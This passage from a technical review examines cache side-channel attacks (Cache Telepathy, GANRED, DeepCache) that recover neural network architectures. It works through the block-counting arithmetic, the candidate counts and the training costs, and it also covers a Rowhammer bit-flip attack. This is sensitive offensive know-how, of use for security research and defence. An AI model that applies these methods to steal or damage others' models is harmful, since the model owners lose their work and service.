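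The library divides m into blocks of size P, k into blocks of size Q and n into blocks of size R. On the machine that Yan and colleagues used, P was 512, Q was 256 and R was 16,384 for eight-byte numbers. The constants vary with the processor's caches, but OpenBLAS is open source, so an attacker can look them up. A block of 512 by 256 takes up a megabyte, four times the size of the test machine's second-level cache, although the paper says it should fit there. This discrepancy doesn't affect the attack, which only requires knowing the block sizes.

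R is so large that the filters of an ordinary layer all fit in one block. For each block of k, the library goes through these steps:

1. It copies the first block of image patches into a separate area of memory.
2. It copies the filters in strips of up to 24, and multiplies each strip by the patches from the first step as soon as it has copied it.
3. It copies the remaining blocks of patches one at a time, and multiplies each by all the filters, which are already in place.

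One routine copies the patches and another copies the filters. An attacker who monitors both sees one call to the patch routine, then a series of calls to the filter routine, then more calls to the patch routine. The number of filter calls equals the number of strips, which gives n, and the number of patch calls equals the number of blocks in m. The sequence repeats for each block of k, so the attacker can count those blocks too.

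Yan and colleagues monitored an instruction in an inner loop of each copying routine, so that each call produces a dense cluster of signals. According to the 2018 preprint of their paper, monitoring the three instructions at which the library's loops begin would not work, because two of them share a cache line and the third is in a line very close by, so the attacker could not tell the loops apart.

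The published example trace shows one block of k and lasts about 26 million clock cycles (about 13,000 checks of 2,000 cycles each). The patch routine runs once, then the filter routine runs 11 times, then the patch routine runs twice more. The layer therefore has three blocks of patches and 11 strips of filters. Flush+Reload and Prime+Probe both reveal this sequence.

Counting alone would give m only to the nearest 512 and k to the nearest 256. To do better, the attacker uses the way OpenBLAS handles remainders. When a dimension isn't an exact multiple of the block size, the library doesn't leave a small block for the end. It adds the remainder to the last full block and splits the total into two equal blocks. The attacker times one of these smaller blocks and one full block, and assumes that the time is proportional to the size. If r is the ratio between the two times, then:

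m = (number of blocks − 2) × P + 2 × r × P

The formula for k is the same, with Q in place of P and times measured over the whole sequence of steps. The paper's formula for n is for matrices wide enough to need several blocks of size R. With a single block it would give a negative number, so for ordinary layers the attacker has to multiply the number of strips by 24 instead.

### One layer of VGG-16

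A layer near the middle of VGG-16 illustrates the formulas. It takes in 128 channels, has 256 filters of 3 by 3, and produces output maps of 56 by 56, so its true dimensions are m = 3,136, k = 1,152 and n = 256. The calculation below uses the paper's block sizes but assumes ideal timings, and is not a published measurement.

The 3,136 patches would fill six blocks of 512 with 64 left over, so OpenBLAS runs five full blocks and splits the remaining 576 patches into two blocks of 288, each taking 0.5625 of a full block's time. The other dimension, 1,152, would fill four blocks of 256 with 128 left over, so OpenBLAS runs three full blocks and two blocks of 192, each taking 0.75 of a full block's time. The 256 filters fill ten strips of 24 and part of an eleventh. The trace therefore has five repetitions, each with seven calls to the patch routine and 11 to the filter routine.

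| Dimension | What the attacker counts | Time of each of the last two blocks | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m | 7 blocks | 0.5625 | 5 × 512 + 2 × 0.5625 × 512 | 3,136 |
| k | 5 blocks | 0.75 | 3 × 256 + 2 × 0.75 × 256 | 1,152 |
| n | 11 strips | not needed | 11 × 24 | 264 |

Yan and colleagues assume that designers make the number of filters a multiple of 64, so the attacker rounds 264 to 256. The previous layer had 128 filters, and 1,152 divided by 128 is nine, so each filter in this layer covers nine pixels, three by three. The attacker now knows the number of filters, their size and the size of the output.

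The attacker can find the filter width from the number of blocks and incoming channels, without the timing. Five blocks mean that k is between 1,025 and 1,280. With 128 incoming channels, filters two, three and four pixels wide would give a k of 512, 1,152 and 2,048, so the filter must be three pixels wide. Knowing how networks are built therefore compensates for much of the measurement error.

The size of the output maps is more sensitive to error. Seven blocks put m between 3,073 and 3,584, which fits square maps with sides of 56, 57, 58 or 59. The attacker needs the timing to choose among these, and real timings are less exact than those in the example. In ResNet-50's first module, where the output maps are also 56 by 56, the published measurement for the last layer was 3,072 instead of 3,136. The nearest square to 3,072 is 55 by 55. An attacker who knows that the network takes images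 224 pixels wide would still arrive at 56, because the measurement implies that the network reduced the width by a factor of 4.04, and the true factor must be a whole number.

Measurements of n had negligible error throughout, according to the paper, where "negligible" means small enough for rounding to remove. For example, one ResNet-50 layer with 128 filters was measured at 118, which rounds to 128, the nearest multiple of 64. Most of the noise comes from miscounting strips, and each miscounted strip changes the result by only 24.

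### When the matrices are too small

The timing method compares the last two blocks of a dimension with a full block. If the dimension is no larger than two blocks, OpenBLAS splits all of it into equal parts and there is no full block, so the attacker learns only a range for its size. With the block sizes above, this affects any layer with at most 1,024 output positions or a k of at most 512. In the small network, m is 256 and k is 27, so the attack would find the number of filters and little else.

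The problem appears in ResNet-50, whose bottleneck design has many 1-by-1 filters and therefore small values of k. ResNet-50 has four kinds of module, and the paper counts four distinct layers in each. For most layers in the second and third modules, the attack found only ranges. The first layer of the second module has 784 output positions, and the attack placed the number between 524 and 1,536. The upper limit is three blocks, although the paper's own rule implies two. The likely reason is that the library copies the filters during the first block, so that block always takes longer. With three blocks, the first is the only full one, so the attack can't judge the other two against it.

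The reported results for VGG-16 are harder to reconcile with the rule. With the usual input of 224 by 224 pixels, the layers in its last two groups have 784 and 196 output positions, so the attacker should again get only ranges. The paper nonetheless lists m as accurately measured for every VGG layer and doesn't explain how.

The attacker can often narrow a range by checking which values would make a working network. In the ResNet-50 example, the previous layer had a measured m of 3,072. Between two connected layers, m can only be divided by the square of a whole number, which leaves 3,072, 768, 341 and so on. Only 768 lies between 524 and 1,536, so the attacker concludes that the width and height were halved. The value 768 is slightly off because the measured 3,072 was, but the attacker's conclusion is correct.

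The same reasoning works for filter sizes, though it doesn't always give a single answer. For the third layer of that module, the measurement put k between 68 and 384. If the layer receives the 118 channels measured in the layer before it, its filter must be one pixel wide, which gives a k of 118. A filter two pixels wide would give 472, which is outside the range. But the layer could also receive its input from the previous module, which would give a different k within the range, so both possibilities stay in the search space.

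### Finding shortcuts from delays

The attacker needs to know which layers are connected as well as how large they are. A shortcut in ResNet-50 ends with an addition that GEMM doesn't perform, but the attacker can detect the time the addition takes.

The framework normalises the output of each matrix multiplication and prepares the next input before the next multiplication starts. This takes time proportional to the combined size of that output and the next input, both of which the attacker has measured. If the gap between two multiplications is much longer than expected from these sizes, the framework has probably added two outputs together.

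Yan and colleagues reconstructed the connections between layers in the first module of ResNet-50. The gap after the fourth layer was much too long, so a shortcut had to end there. Only the first layer's output had the same dimensions as the fourth's, so the shortcut had to start at the first layer. If the second layer took its input from the first, its k would equal the first layer's number of filters times a square number. It did not, so the two layers belong to separate branches. All the reconstructed connections were correct.

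The method failed in the third and fourth modules, where the matrices are small and the framework finishes the work between multiplications too quickly for the extra addition to stand out. There, the attacker has to keep every arrangement in which the dimensions fit. In DeepCache, Liu and colleagues review earlier attacks and conclude that no cache attack recovers how a network's layers are connected, only a smaller set of possibilities. That is correct for ResNet-50 as a whole, although Cache Telepathy did recover the connections within one module.

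### How many candidates remain?

Yan and colleagues measured the attack's success by counting the architectures an attacker would have to consider before and after it. They assumed that the attacker already knows the number of layers and the type of each, which makes the starting count smaller than it would be in reality. For VGG-16, the starting count is the 5.4 × 10¹² given earlier, because each of the five distinct convolutional layers has 352 options.

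The connections between layers add many more possibilities in ResNet-50. The paper counts L × 2^(L−1) ways to connect L layers, or 32 for a module of four layers. Multiplying by the options for each layer gives about 4.9 × 10¹¹ possibilities for one module and 5.8 × 10⁴⁶ for four modules, which the paper rounds to 6 × 10⁴⁶.

The number of networks still possible after the attack was calculated by listing every remaining arrangement of connections. For each arrangement, the numbers of options left for its layers were multiplied together, and the results were added up.

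| Library and technique | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 5.4 × 10¹² | 6 × 10⁴⁶ |
| OpenBLAS, Flush+Reload | 16 | 512 |
| OpenBLAS, Prime+Probe | 16 | 512 |
| MKL, Flush+Reload | 64 | 6,144 |
| MKL, Prime+Probe | 1,936 | 5.7 × 10¹⁵ |

The paper doesn't explain why 16 candidates remain for VGG-16, but pooling would account for exactly that number. VGG-16 has four transitions between its five groups of layers, and at each one the attacker can't tell a pooling layer from a stride of two, which gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations. If this explanation is right, all 16 candidates have the correct number of filters and the correct filter size in every layer, and the attack on OpenBLAS came very close to recovering the full architecture.

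MKL is harder to attack. It is closed source and its block sizes aren't published, but Yan and colleagues worked them out by multiplying larger and larger matrices and noting when the number of blocks increased. For ordinary matrices, MKL follows the same sequence of steps as OpenBLAS. For small matrices, it uses a different routine, which divides only the largest of the three dimensions and skips the copying. The attacker can count the blocks to find the largest dimension, but the time per block gives only the product of the other two, so a layer with a k of 64 and 256 filters would be hard to tell from one with a k of 256 and 64 filters.

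With Flush+Reload, this ambiguity multiplied the number of ResNet-50 candidates by 12. Prime+Probe could not get useful information from the small-matrix routine, so 5.7 × 10¹⁵ candidates remained. Nearly all of this number comes from the fourth module. Without that module the count is 41,472, so the module alone must have about 1.4 × 10¹¹ possibilities. It had 4.9 × 10¹¹ before the attack, so the attacker learned almost nothing about it.

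That result matters because Prime+Probe, unlike Flush+Reload, works without shared memory pages. In the 2018 preprint, Yan and colleagues claimed that Prime+Probe was as accurate as Flush+Reload and that an attacker could use either. They showed a Prime+Probe trace of a single matrix multiplication but used Flush+Reload for the networks. When they ran both techniques on both libraries for the final version, the claim held for OpenBLAS but not for MKL.

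All these results come from one workstation with a four-core Intel Xeon processor. The attacker and victim ran on the same operating system but on different cores, and the victim used a single thread. A server that splits each multiplication among several threads would produce a more complicated trace, and the paper doesn't test this case.

The attack also requires the victim to compute its convolutions with GEMM. Some libraries use other algorithms, such as the Winograd method, which computes a convolution with fewer multiplications. In the preprint, Yan and colleagues wrote that similar cache attacks would work on those too, but they didn't test any.

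### The figure of 10³⁵

Cache Telepathy is known for reducing the search space of VGG from more than 10³⁵ architectures to 16, a figure from the abstract of the 2018 preprint. In that preprint, Yan and colleagues calculated an original search space of about 4 × 10³⁵ for VGG-16, based on 352 options for each of its 13 convolutional layers and six for each of its three fully connected layers. Multiplying those options gives about 2.8 × 10³⁵, but the difference has no practical importance.

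The larger problem was that the starting figure covered all 16 layers, while the preprint's measurements covered only the first layer in each of the five groups. *Cache-Based Side Channels*, Yan's doctoral thesis (2019), had already replaced the figure with 5.4 × 10¹², which counts five layers both before and after the attack. The published abstract by Yan and colleagues has the same figure. The correction doesn't weaken the attack, since 16 candidates remain in either case, but they should be compared with 5.4 × 10¹².

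### What the counts assume

Counting only distinct layers is reasonable for VGG-16. The attacker observes every layer, and layers with the same filters should give similar measurements. The pooling ambiguity also occurs only between groups, so including the repeated layers wouldn't add to it.

The assumption matters more for ResNet-50. The full network has 16 blocks, which the paper reduces to four kinds of module. The 512 candidates cover one module of each kind, an average of nearly five possibilities per module. If the attacker had to resolve all 16 blocks separately, with the same average uncertainty in each, the total would be 512 to the fourth power, or about 69 billion. A sensible attacker would avoid most of this growth by guessing that blocks with similar traces have the same design, but that guess would be less reliable for a network that doesn't repeat its blocks.

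The counts also leave out the fully connected layers. The paper explains how an attacker could measure them, but it reports results only for convolutional layers. VGG-16 has three fully connected layers, and the last has as many neurons as the network has classes, which an attacker would usually know. If the attack revealed nothing about the other two, and each had six possible sizes, there would be up to 36 times as many candidates.

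Rounding to multiples of 64 affects secret designs the most. In the worked example, 11 strips could mean any number of filters from 241 to 264. The attacker chose 256 because it was the only multiple of 64 in that range, and VGG-16 and ResNet-50 use multiples of 64. Networks designed by automated search often use other sizes. Rounding would exclude the correct size for the 144-map layer that Hong and colleagues reconstructed in ProxylessNAS-CPU, since the nearest multiple of 64 is 128.

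If the attacker allowed multiples of eight instead, each strip count would fit three values. With five distinct layers, VGG-16 would then have 3,888 candidates instead of 16. The next layer's k could rule out some of these, because it has to equal the number of filters times the square of the filter width. How many would depend on the accuracy of the timing, and the published results don't include a test with such a network.

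### The cost of training every candidate

An attacker who wants a working copy has to train the candidates to find the right one. Yan and colleagues estimated the cost at $144 per candidate, assuming that each takes two days to train on a graphics chip rented from Amazon at about $3 an hour. Training all 16 candidates for VGG-16 on OpenBLAS would cost about $2,000, and all 512 for ResNet-50 about $74,000. For ResNet-50 on MKL, training the 6,144 candidates that remain after Flush+Reload would cost more than $884,000.

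At the same rate, training all 1,936 candidates for VGG-16 on MKL with Prime+Probe would cost about $279,000, and training the 3,888 candidates on OpenBLAS whose filter numbers are multiples of eight would cost about $560,000. Training every candidate for ResNet-50 on MKL with Prime+Probe is infeasible because it would cost 8 × 10¹⁷ dollars.

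## Does the attack work when no code is shared?

DeepRecon and Cache Telepathy both depend on library code that the attacker can study in advance. If the victim runs a network without such a library, the attacker has no routines to look up. In two later attacks, GANRED and DeepCache, the attacker instead runs known networks or layers, records their traces, and looks for those that resemble the victim's.

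### What a library gives the attacker

When the attacker and victim use the same library, they share the memory pages that Flush+Reload needs, and the attacker can use the library's code to interpret the victim's memory accesses. For example, a call to OpenBLAS's filter routine represents up to 24 more filters, but only someone who has read the code would know that.

Surveys of these attacks tend to treat shared memory and knowledge of the library's routines as one requirement. In *A Survey on Side-Channel-based Reverse Engineering Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, Liu, Zuzak and colleagues (2021) write that DeepRecon and Cache Telepathy are impossible unless all processes on the processor share the library. In the DeepCache paper, Liu and colleagues list shared memory as a requirement of Cache Telepathy even when it uses Prime+Probe. That seems too strict, because a victim with a private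 copy of OpenBLAS would still run the same routines in the same order. An attacker using Prime+Probe has to know those routines but doesn't need to share memory pages with the victim.

The University of Maryland's *Work by Srivastava, Liu wins Best Paper Award* (2020) points out that the library's code is often proprietary and that the operating system may have switched off memory sharing.

### Building a copy layer by layer

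Yuntao Liu and Ankur Srivastava of the University of Maryland presented GANRED in 2020. It uses Prime+Probe on the last-level cache, and the attacker doesn't need to know which function caused which cache miss. It works as follows:

1. The attacker records the cache trace that the victim's network leaves.
2. It builds a network of its own with a single layer, tries every option on a list for that layer, and records a trace for each.
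3. It keeps the option whose trace is closest to the victim's.
4. It adds another layer and repeats the comparison, until it reaches the last layer.

The name GANRED refers to generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces imitations and a second learns to tell them from real examples. In GANRED, the attacker's growing network is the imitation, and a fixed formula, the root-mean-square error, replaces the second network. The attacker subtracts one trace from the other entry by entry, squares the differences, averages them and takes the square root. If the entries were 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss, two traces that differed in 9 of 100 entries would have an error of 0.3.

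Liu, Zuzak and colleagues at the University of Maryland report that GANRED reconstructed the precise structure of AlexNet, VGG-11, VGG-16 and VGG-19. Earlier attacks only narrowed the search space, and the researchers suggest that the whole cache trace may contain more information than the calls to a few functions.

The university also reports that the effort grows only linearly with the number of layers, because the attacker settles one layer before starting the next. Yan and colleagues counted 352 options for a convolutional layer, though GANRED's list may have been longer or shorter. With 352 options per layer, the attacker would need at most 13 × 352, or 4,576, comparisons for the 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16, instead of searching about 10³³ combinations to choose all 13 at once.

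This saving depends on identifying each layer correctly. A mistake in the first layer changes the size of the data that the second receives, so it could mislead the rest of the search. Park, Kong and colleagues (2026) also point out in *DNN Latency Sequencing* that GANRED assumes a predefined set of architectures. If the victim's layer isn't in the set, the attacker can only choose the closest incorrect one. All four of the recovered networks are well-known designs whose layers form a chain, so the attacker had no shortcut connections to find.

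GANRED's attacker doesn't have to read the victim's library but presumably has to run the same one, because the comparison works only if the same layer leaves a similar trace in both networks.

### When a compiler builds the network

A deep learning compiler translates a trained network into a program for one kind of processor. This program, called a DNN executable, contains its own code for every layer and calls no outside library for the arithmetic. DeepCache attacks executables from two such compilers, TVM and Glow. Liu and colleagues report that Amazon uses TVM to speed up its machine learning services and that PyTorch has included compilation since version 2.0. They add that these compilers are mainly for cheaper, lower-power hardware, because graphics chip makers supply their own well-tuned libraries.

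The paper calls each compiled step an operator. In the tests, an operator is a convolutional, fully connected or pooling layer, together with any activation function the compiler has merged into it.

Compilation removes what the earlier attacks relied on. Flush+Reload fails because no other program uses the same pages, and de-duplication has no second copy to merge. Cache Telepathy fails because the compiler generates new code for each network, so there is no standard routine to study.

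Liu and colleagues argue that GANRED fails too. The compiler first merges neighbouring steps and then tunes each operator separately, so the same convolution can have quite different code in two networks. The attacker's partial copy might therefore leave a different trace from the victim's complete network, even if every layer so far is correct. Liu and colleagues base this argument on how compilers work and report no test of GANRED on an executable.

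An attacker who can copy the executable file doesn't need cache timing. *NeuroDeX* (2025) describes a tool that turns such files back into high-level models by recognising the operators and their settings. DeepCache is for an attacker who can make the program run on a shared machine but can't read its executable file.

### Efficient code leaves a pattern

Compilers remove the old source of leakage but create another. Like OpenBLAS, they divide a large calculation into blocks that fit in the cache. OpenBLAS uses the same block sizes for every layer, so Cache Telepathy can convert a count of blocks into a dimension. A compiler chooses different blocks for each operator, so the attacker can't do the same conversion but can recognise the operator from its blocks.

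The paper's example is a convolution that takes 128 maps of 29 by 29 values and produces 256 maps of 14 by 14, using 3-by-3 filters. A simple program would calculate the 50,176 outputs one at a time, using all 1,152 weights of a filter for each. It would constantly read from new places in memory, so the cache would help little.

The compiled program instead calculates the outputs in blocks of 224, each covering 32 filters at seven neighbouring positions (half a row of the output map). Within a block, it works through the incoming maps eight at a time and reuses each group of numbers while it is in the cache. With eight groups of filters, 14 rows and two halves per row, there are also 224 blocks. Both programs do the same 57.8 million multiplications, but the compiled program repeats nearly the same sequence of memory accesses for every block.

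An attacker who watches the cache sees this repetition as a recurring pattern. DeepCache identifies an operator by the pattern, which comes from the loops inside a block, and by how many times it recurs, which comes from the loops that move from block to block. If the layer had twice as many filters, the compiler would need more blocks or larger ones, so the pattern, the count or both would change.

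Liu and colleagues first checked this idea on simulated, noise-free traces. Three convolutions from ResNet18 and VGG16, with different filter sizes or channel counts, each produced a different pattern. Real traces are much harder to read because one round of Prime+Probe takes thousands of clock cycles, and the victim's later accesses can hide its earlier ones.

### From a trace to an operator

DeepCache treats the trace as a table of ones and zeros, with a row for each round of probing and a column for each cache set. It analyses this table with two neural networks of its own.

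One of them, the feature extractor, converts a piece of the trace into a short list of numbers, for example 128 of them. It is an image classifier, a ResNet, that treats the table as a picture. The attacker trains it by contrastive learning. Two traces of the same operator should give similar lists despite the noise, and traces of different operators should give different ones. To measure similarity, the attacker multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products, which is their dot product. For an unknown trace x, the probability that it belongs to operator i is then

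P(i | x) = exp(F(xᵢ) · F(x)) / Σₖ exp(F(xₖ) · F(x))

where F is the extractor, xᵢ is a known trace of operator i, and the sum runs over all operators in the training batch. Training raises this probability when x is another trace of operator i, and lowers it when x comes from a different operator. The extractor sees only randomly chosen snippets of each trace, so it learns to recognise the pattern wherever the recording happens to start.

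The attacker uses the other network to count how often the pattern recurs. In most of the trace, each row looks like the previous one shifted slightly, because the victim moves steadily through memory. At the boundary between two repetitions, the trace changes abruptly. The attacker trains the network to compress and reconstruct the rows. Because boundaries are rare, the network learns to reconstruct the ordinary rows and does badly on the boundaries. A large reconstruction error therefore marks the start of a new repetition, and the attacker counts these errors.

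The counting network also receives a table meant to show which cache sets the victim uses at the same time. The printed formula, which may be a misprint, only averages how often each set in a pair is in use, so a pair the victim never uses together can score as high as a pair it always uses together.

The attacker uses the pattern and the count to search a database of operators that it compiled and recorded beforehand. Each record contains an operator's type, its hyper-parameters and the arrangement of its weights in memory, and the attacker reads these from the best match. To cover a new kind of operator, the attacker only has to add a record, whereas an ordinary classifier would need retraining.

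The paper describes all this for the trace of a single operator and doesn't explain how the attacker divides a recording of a whole network into operators. Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2026), in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, write that the counting network finds the transitions between layers, but Liu and colleagues use it to find repetitions within one operator.

### How accurate is DeepCache?

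Liu and colleagues collected 30 image networks from a public model library and held back two, VGG16 and ResNet18, as victims. The paper reports 372 operators across all 30 networks, but a conference talk on the same work, *The Devil is in the (Micro-) Architectures* (Chen and Liu, 2024), gives 372 as the number in the 28 non-victim networks. Liu and colleagues compiled every network with both TVM and Glow and ran the attack on one desktop processor, an Intel Core i7-9700K.

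| Cache and target | ResNet18, TVM | VGG16, TVM | ResNet18, Glow | VGG16, Glow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-level: operator types | 95.2% | 88.2% | 94.4% | 81.3% |
| First-level: hyper-parameters | 96.2% | 89.5% | 71.9% | 87.5% |
| First-level: weight layouts | 100% | 100% | 71.0% | 100% |
| Last-level: operator types | 95.2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Last-level: hyper-parameters | 92.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
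| Last-level: weight layouts | 91.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These percentages come from very few operators. According to the paper, VGG16 has 21 and ResNet18 has 23, but the results for operator types fit slightly smaller totals: 95.2% is 20 out of 21, and 81.3% is 13 out of 16. One mistake lowers a score by about five or six percentage points, so small differences between the columns mean little.

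An attacker using the first-level cache can correct some mistakes by hand. A wrong match usually has a low similarity score, so the attacker has reason to suspect it. The attacker can then look further down the list of matches for an operator whose input and output sizes fit its neighbours, and check that the resulting network makes sense. Liu and colleagues say that this would fix 8 of 11 errors, though elsewhere they count 12 errors in the same results. They also knew the correct answers, whereas a real attacker would have to decide without them which matches to distrust and which corrections to accept.

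### Why the harder channel gave better results

With Glow, the attack recovered ResNet18's hyper-parameters with 100% accuracy through the last-level cache, compared with 71.9% through the first-level cache, even though the last-level cache is normally harder to attack.

Liu and colleagues traced most of the difference to inefficient code from Glow. In one convolution that the attack failed to recognise, the inner loop runs 512 times and reads two new cache lines each time, for a total of 64 kilobytes. The first-level data cache holds 32 kilobytes, so the loop fills it twice before the attacker finishes one round of probing. The attacker learns almost nothing except that the victim used every cache set. According to the paper, this explains 9 of the 12 errors.

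The same loop takes up only a small part of the 12-megabyte last-level cache. Its accesses spread over many more sets, so some sets stay untouched during a round and a pattern remains visible. TVM's code makes better use of the first-level cache, which leaves a clearer pattern there too. Liu and colleagues expect the first-level attack to become more effective if Glow's developers improve its optimisations.

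The paper also suggests that the last-level cache carries more information because it has more sets. That can't be the direct reason, because the attacker watched only 64 of them, the same number as the first-level cache has. The larger cache probably helps because each set receives fewer of the victim's accesses and so fills more slowly.

The last-level cache gave clearly better results than the first-level cache for Glow, but its advantage for TVM is doubtful. For ResNet18 compiled with TVM, its results were the same for operator types and slightly worse for hyper-parameters and weight layouts.

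The last-level attack is the more realistic of the two, but it depended on huge pages. To fill a cache set, the attacker has to find addresses in its own memory that map to that set. The last-level cache assigns addresses to sets by their physical address, which programs normally can't see, and distributes them among several slices by a rule that Intel doesn't publish. Huge pages are continuous blocks of memory, commonly two megabytes instead of four kilobytes, and they reveal more of the physical address. Whether a cloud customer can get them depends on how the provider has configured the machine.

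### Known layers in a new network

Keeping VGG16 and ResNet18 out of the training data is a fair precaution, but it doesn't mean their layers were new to DeepCache. DeepCache always outputs an operator from its database, so it could identify every operator of VGG16 only if the database already contained a record with the right type and hyper-parameters for each.

This is plausible, because public image networks reuse the same sizes. VGG19, for example, has the same kinds of convolution as VGG16 but repeats some of them more often. The experiment therefore tests whether the attacker can recognise familiar layers in a network it hasn't recorded, but not whether it can recognise a layer of unfamiliar size, such as the 144-map layer in ProxylessNAS-CPU. The attacker has the compiler, so it could prepare records for unusual sizes too, but the number of combinations grows quickly, and similar records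 would be harder to tell apart.

The problem that Liu and colleagues found in GANRED could also affect DeepCache's comparison. If the compiler can generate different code for the same convolution in different networks, a record from one network won't always match a victim built from another. The high accuracy suggests that the code was similar enough for these two victims, but both belong to large families of related networks, so they may have been easy cases.

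A victim could make the match less likely by tuning the executable in an unusual way. Liu and colleagues assume that the victim uses the compiler's default optimisations, and that these always produce the same loops for a given architecture. But TVM also has an automatic tuner, which generates many versions of an operator and selects the fastest on the target hardware. Mindgard, a security company, describes an experiment in which more of this tuning made architectures harder to infer, though it used DeepSniffer, a different side-channel attack whose classifier had been trained on standard implementations.

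The two findings are compatible because tuned code misleads an attacker who has trained on other code, while DeepCache's attacker trains on the output of the victim's own compiler. The DeepCache experiments don't cover the intermediate case of an attacker who knows the compiler but not the tuning.

### How the operators connect

A list of operators still doesn't show which one feeds into which. Liu and colleagues start from the same formula as Cache Telepathy, which gives N × 2^(N−1) possible connection graphs for N operators. That is about 22 million graphs for VGG16's 21 operators and 96 million for ResNet18's 23.

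As in the earlier attacks, the attacker discards every graph in which the sizes of connected operators don't match. In the paper's example from ResNet18, this leaves only one of the 128 possible arrangements of one shortcut. The attacker is left with 16 possible graphs for the complete VGG16 network and 80 for the complete ResNet18.

Cache Telepathy also left 16 candidates for VGG-16, but the match with DeepCache is a coincidence. Cache Telepathy's count includes uncertainty about layer sizes and pooling, while DeepCache counts only the possible connections, taking the operators and their sizes as known. If the attacker has misidentified an operator, the correct graph may not be among DeepCache's 16 candidates.

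### The arrangement of the weights

DeepCache also recovers the order in which the executable stores its weights, which earlier attacks didn't look for. Processors have instructions that multiply several pairs of numbers at once, but the numbers must be next to each other in memory. The compiler therefore rearranges the weights to suit these instructions and the blocks it has chosen.

For a convolution with 512 incoming channels and 512 filters of size 3 by 3, the usual table of weights is 512 × 512 × 3 × 3. In one of the paper's examples, the compiler stores it as 16 × 1 × 3 × 3 × 512 × 32. Both tables contain 2,359,296 weights, but the second divides the filters into 16 groups of 32 and stores the 32 weights that the processor uses together next to each other.

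The layout doesn't reveal the values of the weights. But an attacker who obtains the raw contents of memory by some other method needs the layout to know which number belongs to which filter. Liu and colleagues write that earlier work on stealing weights had overlooked this problem.

The attacker gets the layout from the matching database record, so the layout is normally right when the match is right. In the first-level results for TVM, all the layouts were correct even though some operator types weren't, because DeepCache misidentified only operators such as pooling layers, which have no weights to arrange.

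### A further use for the architecture

An executable's code depends on the network's architecture, not its weights. An attacker who knows the architecture and the compiler can therefore build a program much like the victim's, even with entirely different training data. Chen and Liu used this to damage networks rather than copy them. Their attack uses Rowhammer, a hardware fault that lets a program change bits in neighbouring memory, to target the executable's code instead of its weights.

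Chen and Liu searched their own copy of the network for single bits that, when flipped, would reduce it to random guessing. When they used one copy, 45% of the bits they found also worked on a victim with different weights. When they used several copies trained on random noise, 70% did. On real hardware, they needed to flip about 1.4 bits on average to ruin a network. They name DeepCache as one way to obtain the architecture, but their talk presents the two attacks separately and gives no results for using one after the other.

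### Has anyone repeated these attacks?

Nobody seems to have independently replicated GANRED or DeepCache, even though Liu and colleagues released their prototype. The 2026 survey by Mohammadi and colleagues summarises DeepCache but reports no new test of it. One passage of the survey cites DeepCache as an example of Flush+Reload on shared libraries, although a later passage correctly describes it as using Prime+Probe and needing no shared library.

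The closest successor is DNN Latency Sequencing, which Park and colleagues presented in 2026. It targets networks inside Intel SGX enclaves, protected areas of memory that even the operating system can't read. The attacker interrupts the victim after nearly every instruction and measures how long each one took. The attack recovered architectures from these times with 97.3% accuracy for the library Darknet, 96.4% for TensorFlow Lite and 93.6% for ONNX Runtime.

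This test is wider than DeepCache's, which had two victims, because Park and colleagues also used randomly generated networks. But their attacker controls the operating system, so it has far more power than an ordinary program on the same machine. It also knows the victim's library and version and can analyse the code beforehand, as in the attacks on TensorFlow and OpenBLAS. The study therefore doesn't show whether an ordinary program could recover an unfamiliar design from a DNN executable.

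For DNN executables, the only evidence from cache timing is still DeepCache's results for two networks on one processor. Several groups have published attacks that use cache timing or similar channels to recover the architectures of networks running on a known library. Computer Architecture Today, a blog for researchers in processor design, stated in 2026 that such attacks had recovered architectures "across the board", but that claim is broader than the cache-timing evidence for DNN executables.

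## Can cache timing reveal the weights?

The attacks on shared libraries and on DNN executables all recover only the architecture. Cache timing can reveal the weights only if they affect how the victim uses the cache, and in an ordinary network they don't. A cache attacker observes which memory locations the victim accesses, but not the values stored there. A dense network multiplies every input by every weight, even a weight of zero, so it accesses the same locations in the same order whatever its weights are.

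### Two networks with one trace

Two networks, A and B, each have a fully connected layer with two inputs and two neurons, so each layer's weights form a 2 by 2 matrix. In network A, the first neuron has the weights 1 and 2, and the second has 3 and 4. In network B, the first neuron has 0.5 and −1, and the second has 0 and 7. Both networks receive the inputs 5 and 10.

| Step | What the program reads from memory | Network A | Network B |
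|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first weight, first input | 1 × 5 = 5 | 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 |
| 2 | second weight, second input | 2 × 10 = 20 | −1 × 10 = −10 |
| 3 | third weight, first input | 3 × 5 = 15 | 0 × 5 = 0 |
| 4 | fourth weight, second input | 4 × 10 = 40 | 7 × 10 = 70 |

Each neuron adds its two products, so A's outputs are 25 and 55, and B's are −7.5 and 70. The program reads the same memory locations in the same order for both networks, so even an attacker who could see the location of every read would record identical traces. A real attacker sees much less, because the four weights take only 16 bytes and normally share one 64-byte cache line.

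Cache attacks on cryptography work because the operations the targeted code performs depend on the secret. The routine that Yarom and Falkner monitored carried out an extra multiplication only when a bit of the key was one, so the order of the operations revealed the key. Dense matrix multiplication performs the same operations whatever the weights are. Some other parts of a network do access memory addresses that depend on the data, such as the table in which a language model looks up each word, but those addresses depend on the text rather than the weights.

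### How firm is the evidence?

Hong and colleagues tested the argument while developing DeepRecon. They changed a network's inputs and weights and used GCOV, a tool that records how often each line of a program runs, to observe the functions that do the arithmetic. TensorFlow's matrix multiplication ran the same way each time, so they could not estimate the inputs or the weights.

They suggested that this limit applies generally to cache attacks that monitor a network's instructions, and that an attacker who wanted the weights would in effect need a way to read the victim's memory. They called this a hypothesis, and they tested only one version of one framework. GCOV also only counts how often each line of code runs, so it would not reveal whether a program ran the same lines but read different data, or whether a multiplication took longer for some numbers than for others.

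DeepCache offers some support for the first point. Prime+Probe also detects a program's data reads, and DeepCache found that the loops behind those reads depend only on the architecture.

Neither DeepCache nor Cache Telepathy recovers any weights. Mohammadi and colleagues write in their survey that attacks such as these can recover a network's "architecture and parameters". In machine learning, "parameters" usually means the weights, but the survey's statement is correct only for hyper-parameters.

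### Programs that skip zeros

The argument assumes a dense network, but developers often prune a network by setting its least important weights to zero. If the program still multiplies by those zeros, its trace stays the same. To save time, however, a sparse program stores only the nonzero weights and their positions, and skips the multiplications by zero.

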